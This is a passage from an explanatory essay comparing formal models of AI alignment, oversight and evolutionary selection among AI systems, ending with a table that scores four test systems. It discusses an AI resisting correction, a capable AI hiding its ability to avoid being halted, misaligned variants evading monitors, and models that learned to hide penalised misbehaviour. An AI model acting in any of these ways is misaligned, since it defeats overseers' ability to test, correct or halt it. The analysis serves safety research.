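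Mohseni accepts that an AI with modest goals would have no reason to take what people have, so people who care only about consumption would lose nothing if bargaining failed. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it has a reason to resist. For it to accept correction, its alignment must be at least ρg/(ρg + c), where ρ is the chance that people use their control to correct it, g is how well it is achieving its goal (at most 1) and c is how much people value control. With g = 1 and c = 0.25, the minimum is 0.67 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.78 when ρ is 0.9. More effective oversight therefore requires a better aligned AI. The minimum doesn't rise with capability.

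The same paper gives a reason to be careful with a bar that depends on capability. If people halt any AI they find to be highly capable, a capable AI does better by hiding its ability, as long as the downside of hiding is small enough. This also applies to aligned systems if they value continuing to run. People then can't rely on tests to measure the capability that the bar depends on.

### Would evolution supply enough alignment?

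Aligned AI systems leave some of their resources to people, so competition between AI systems might eliminate alignment. In Mohseni's model, misaligned variants spread if their expected penalty is smaller than the share of resources that aligned variants leave to people. Suppose aligned variants leave 25%. If monitors catch misaligned variants 40% of the time and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 20%, so the misaligned variants take over.

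*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how alignment can survive without penalties. Its model has no bargaining. AI systems that copy themselves more become more common, and human and AI populations affect each other's growth. An aligned system spends some of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. Systems of one lineage share the same technology, so they can all fail together. If people then restore the systems that helped them, alignment works like insurance, because an aligned system gives up some copying in exchange for being restored after a failure.

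Here is a simple version with invented numbers. In nine periods out of ten, self-directed copies double and aligned copies grow by half. In the tenth, a shared failure destroys 99% of the self-directed copies, and people restore all of the aligned ones. Over the long run, an entirely self-directed lineage grows by about 18% a period and an entirely aligned one by 44%. The best mixture, with about 39% aligned, grows by 55%. Selection therefore favours some alignment, but much less than full alignment.

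The advantage depends on people targeting their help accurately and on the AI needing that help. If half of the self-directed copies could recover by themselves, the best share of aligned copies in this example would be zero. Lo and Zhao also show that a growing AI population can spread limited human help too thinly. People may also stop targeting their help, because checking how each system behaves takes effort while everyone shares the benefit.

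Both papers from November reach a similar conclusion, that AI's dependence on people protects them for a while but may then disappear. Mohseni works out how much alignment people need, while Lo and Zhao work out how much selection is likely to produce. Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour some alignment but not enough for humans to survive. They are slightly more hopeful about AI that can't restore itself. Under their assumptions, it can't drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers shrink as the number of people who repair it falls.

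Mohseni and Lo and Zhao reach different conclusions about penalties. In Mohseni's selection result, a bigger penalty can only help. In Lo and Zhao's model, if people judge behaviour imperfectly, a very strong penalty can make looking aligned or evading control more rewarding than complying. Lo and Zhao's result seems more realistic for current systems, because they cite an experiment in which reasoning models penalised for visible misbehaviour learned to hide it.

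### The four test systems under five models

The bargaining, evolutionary and additive models can't give a figure for the four test systems because they need more than capability (C) and alignment (A). The additive model needs s and b. The other models can give a figure. The threshold here is 0.8.

| System (C, A) | Product | Signed product | Benefit minus harm | Threshold | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
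| (2, 0.9) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.72 | 2 | 0.2 |
| (10, 0.9) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0.9 |
| (2, 0.2) | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (10, 0.2) | 2 | −6 | −14 | 0 | 0.2 |

The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column. All five models rank the strong, well-aligned system first, and under all five, fixing the alignment of the strong, badly aligned system is worthwhile. A developer facing either choice doesn't need to know which model is right, unless the cost of the fix is close to its value.

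Upgrading the weak, badly aligned system increases its benefit under the product model, makes no difference under the threshold and weakest-link models, and reduces its benefit under the signed product and benefit-minus-harm models. The product is also the only model in which the strong, badly aligned system scores higher than the weak, well-aligned one.

The choice between the signed product and benefit minus harm matters for a partly fixed system. At C = 10 and A = 0.6, the signed product gives +2 and benefit minus harm gives −2, so the developer would release the system under the signed product and hold it back under benefit minus harm.

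The size of a negative score doesn't matter if the developer can keep the system switched off. The developer then gets zero from it under the signed product, benefit-minus-harm and threshold models, whether its score is −6 or −14. The size does matter if the alignment score might be wrong, or if the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.
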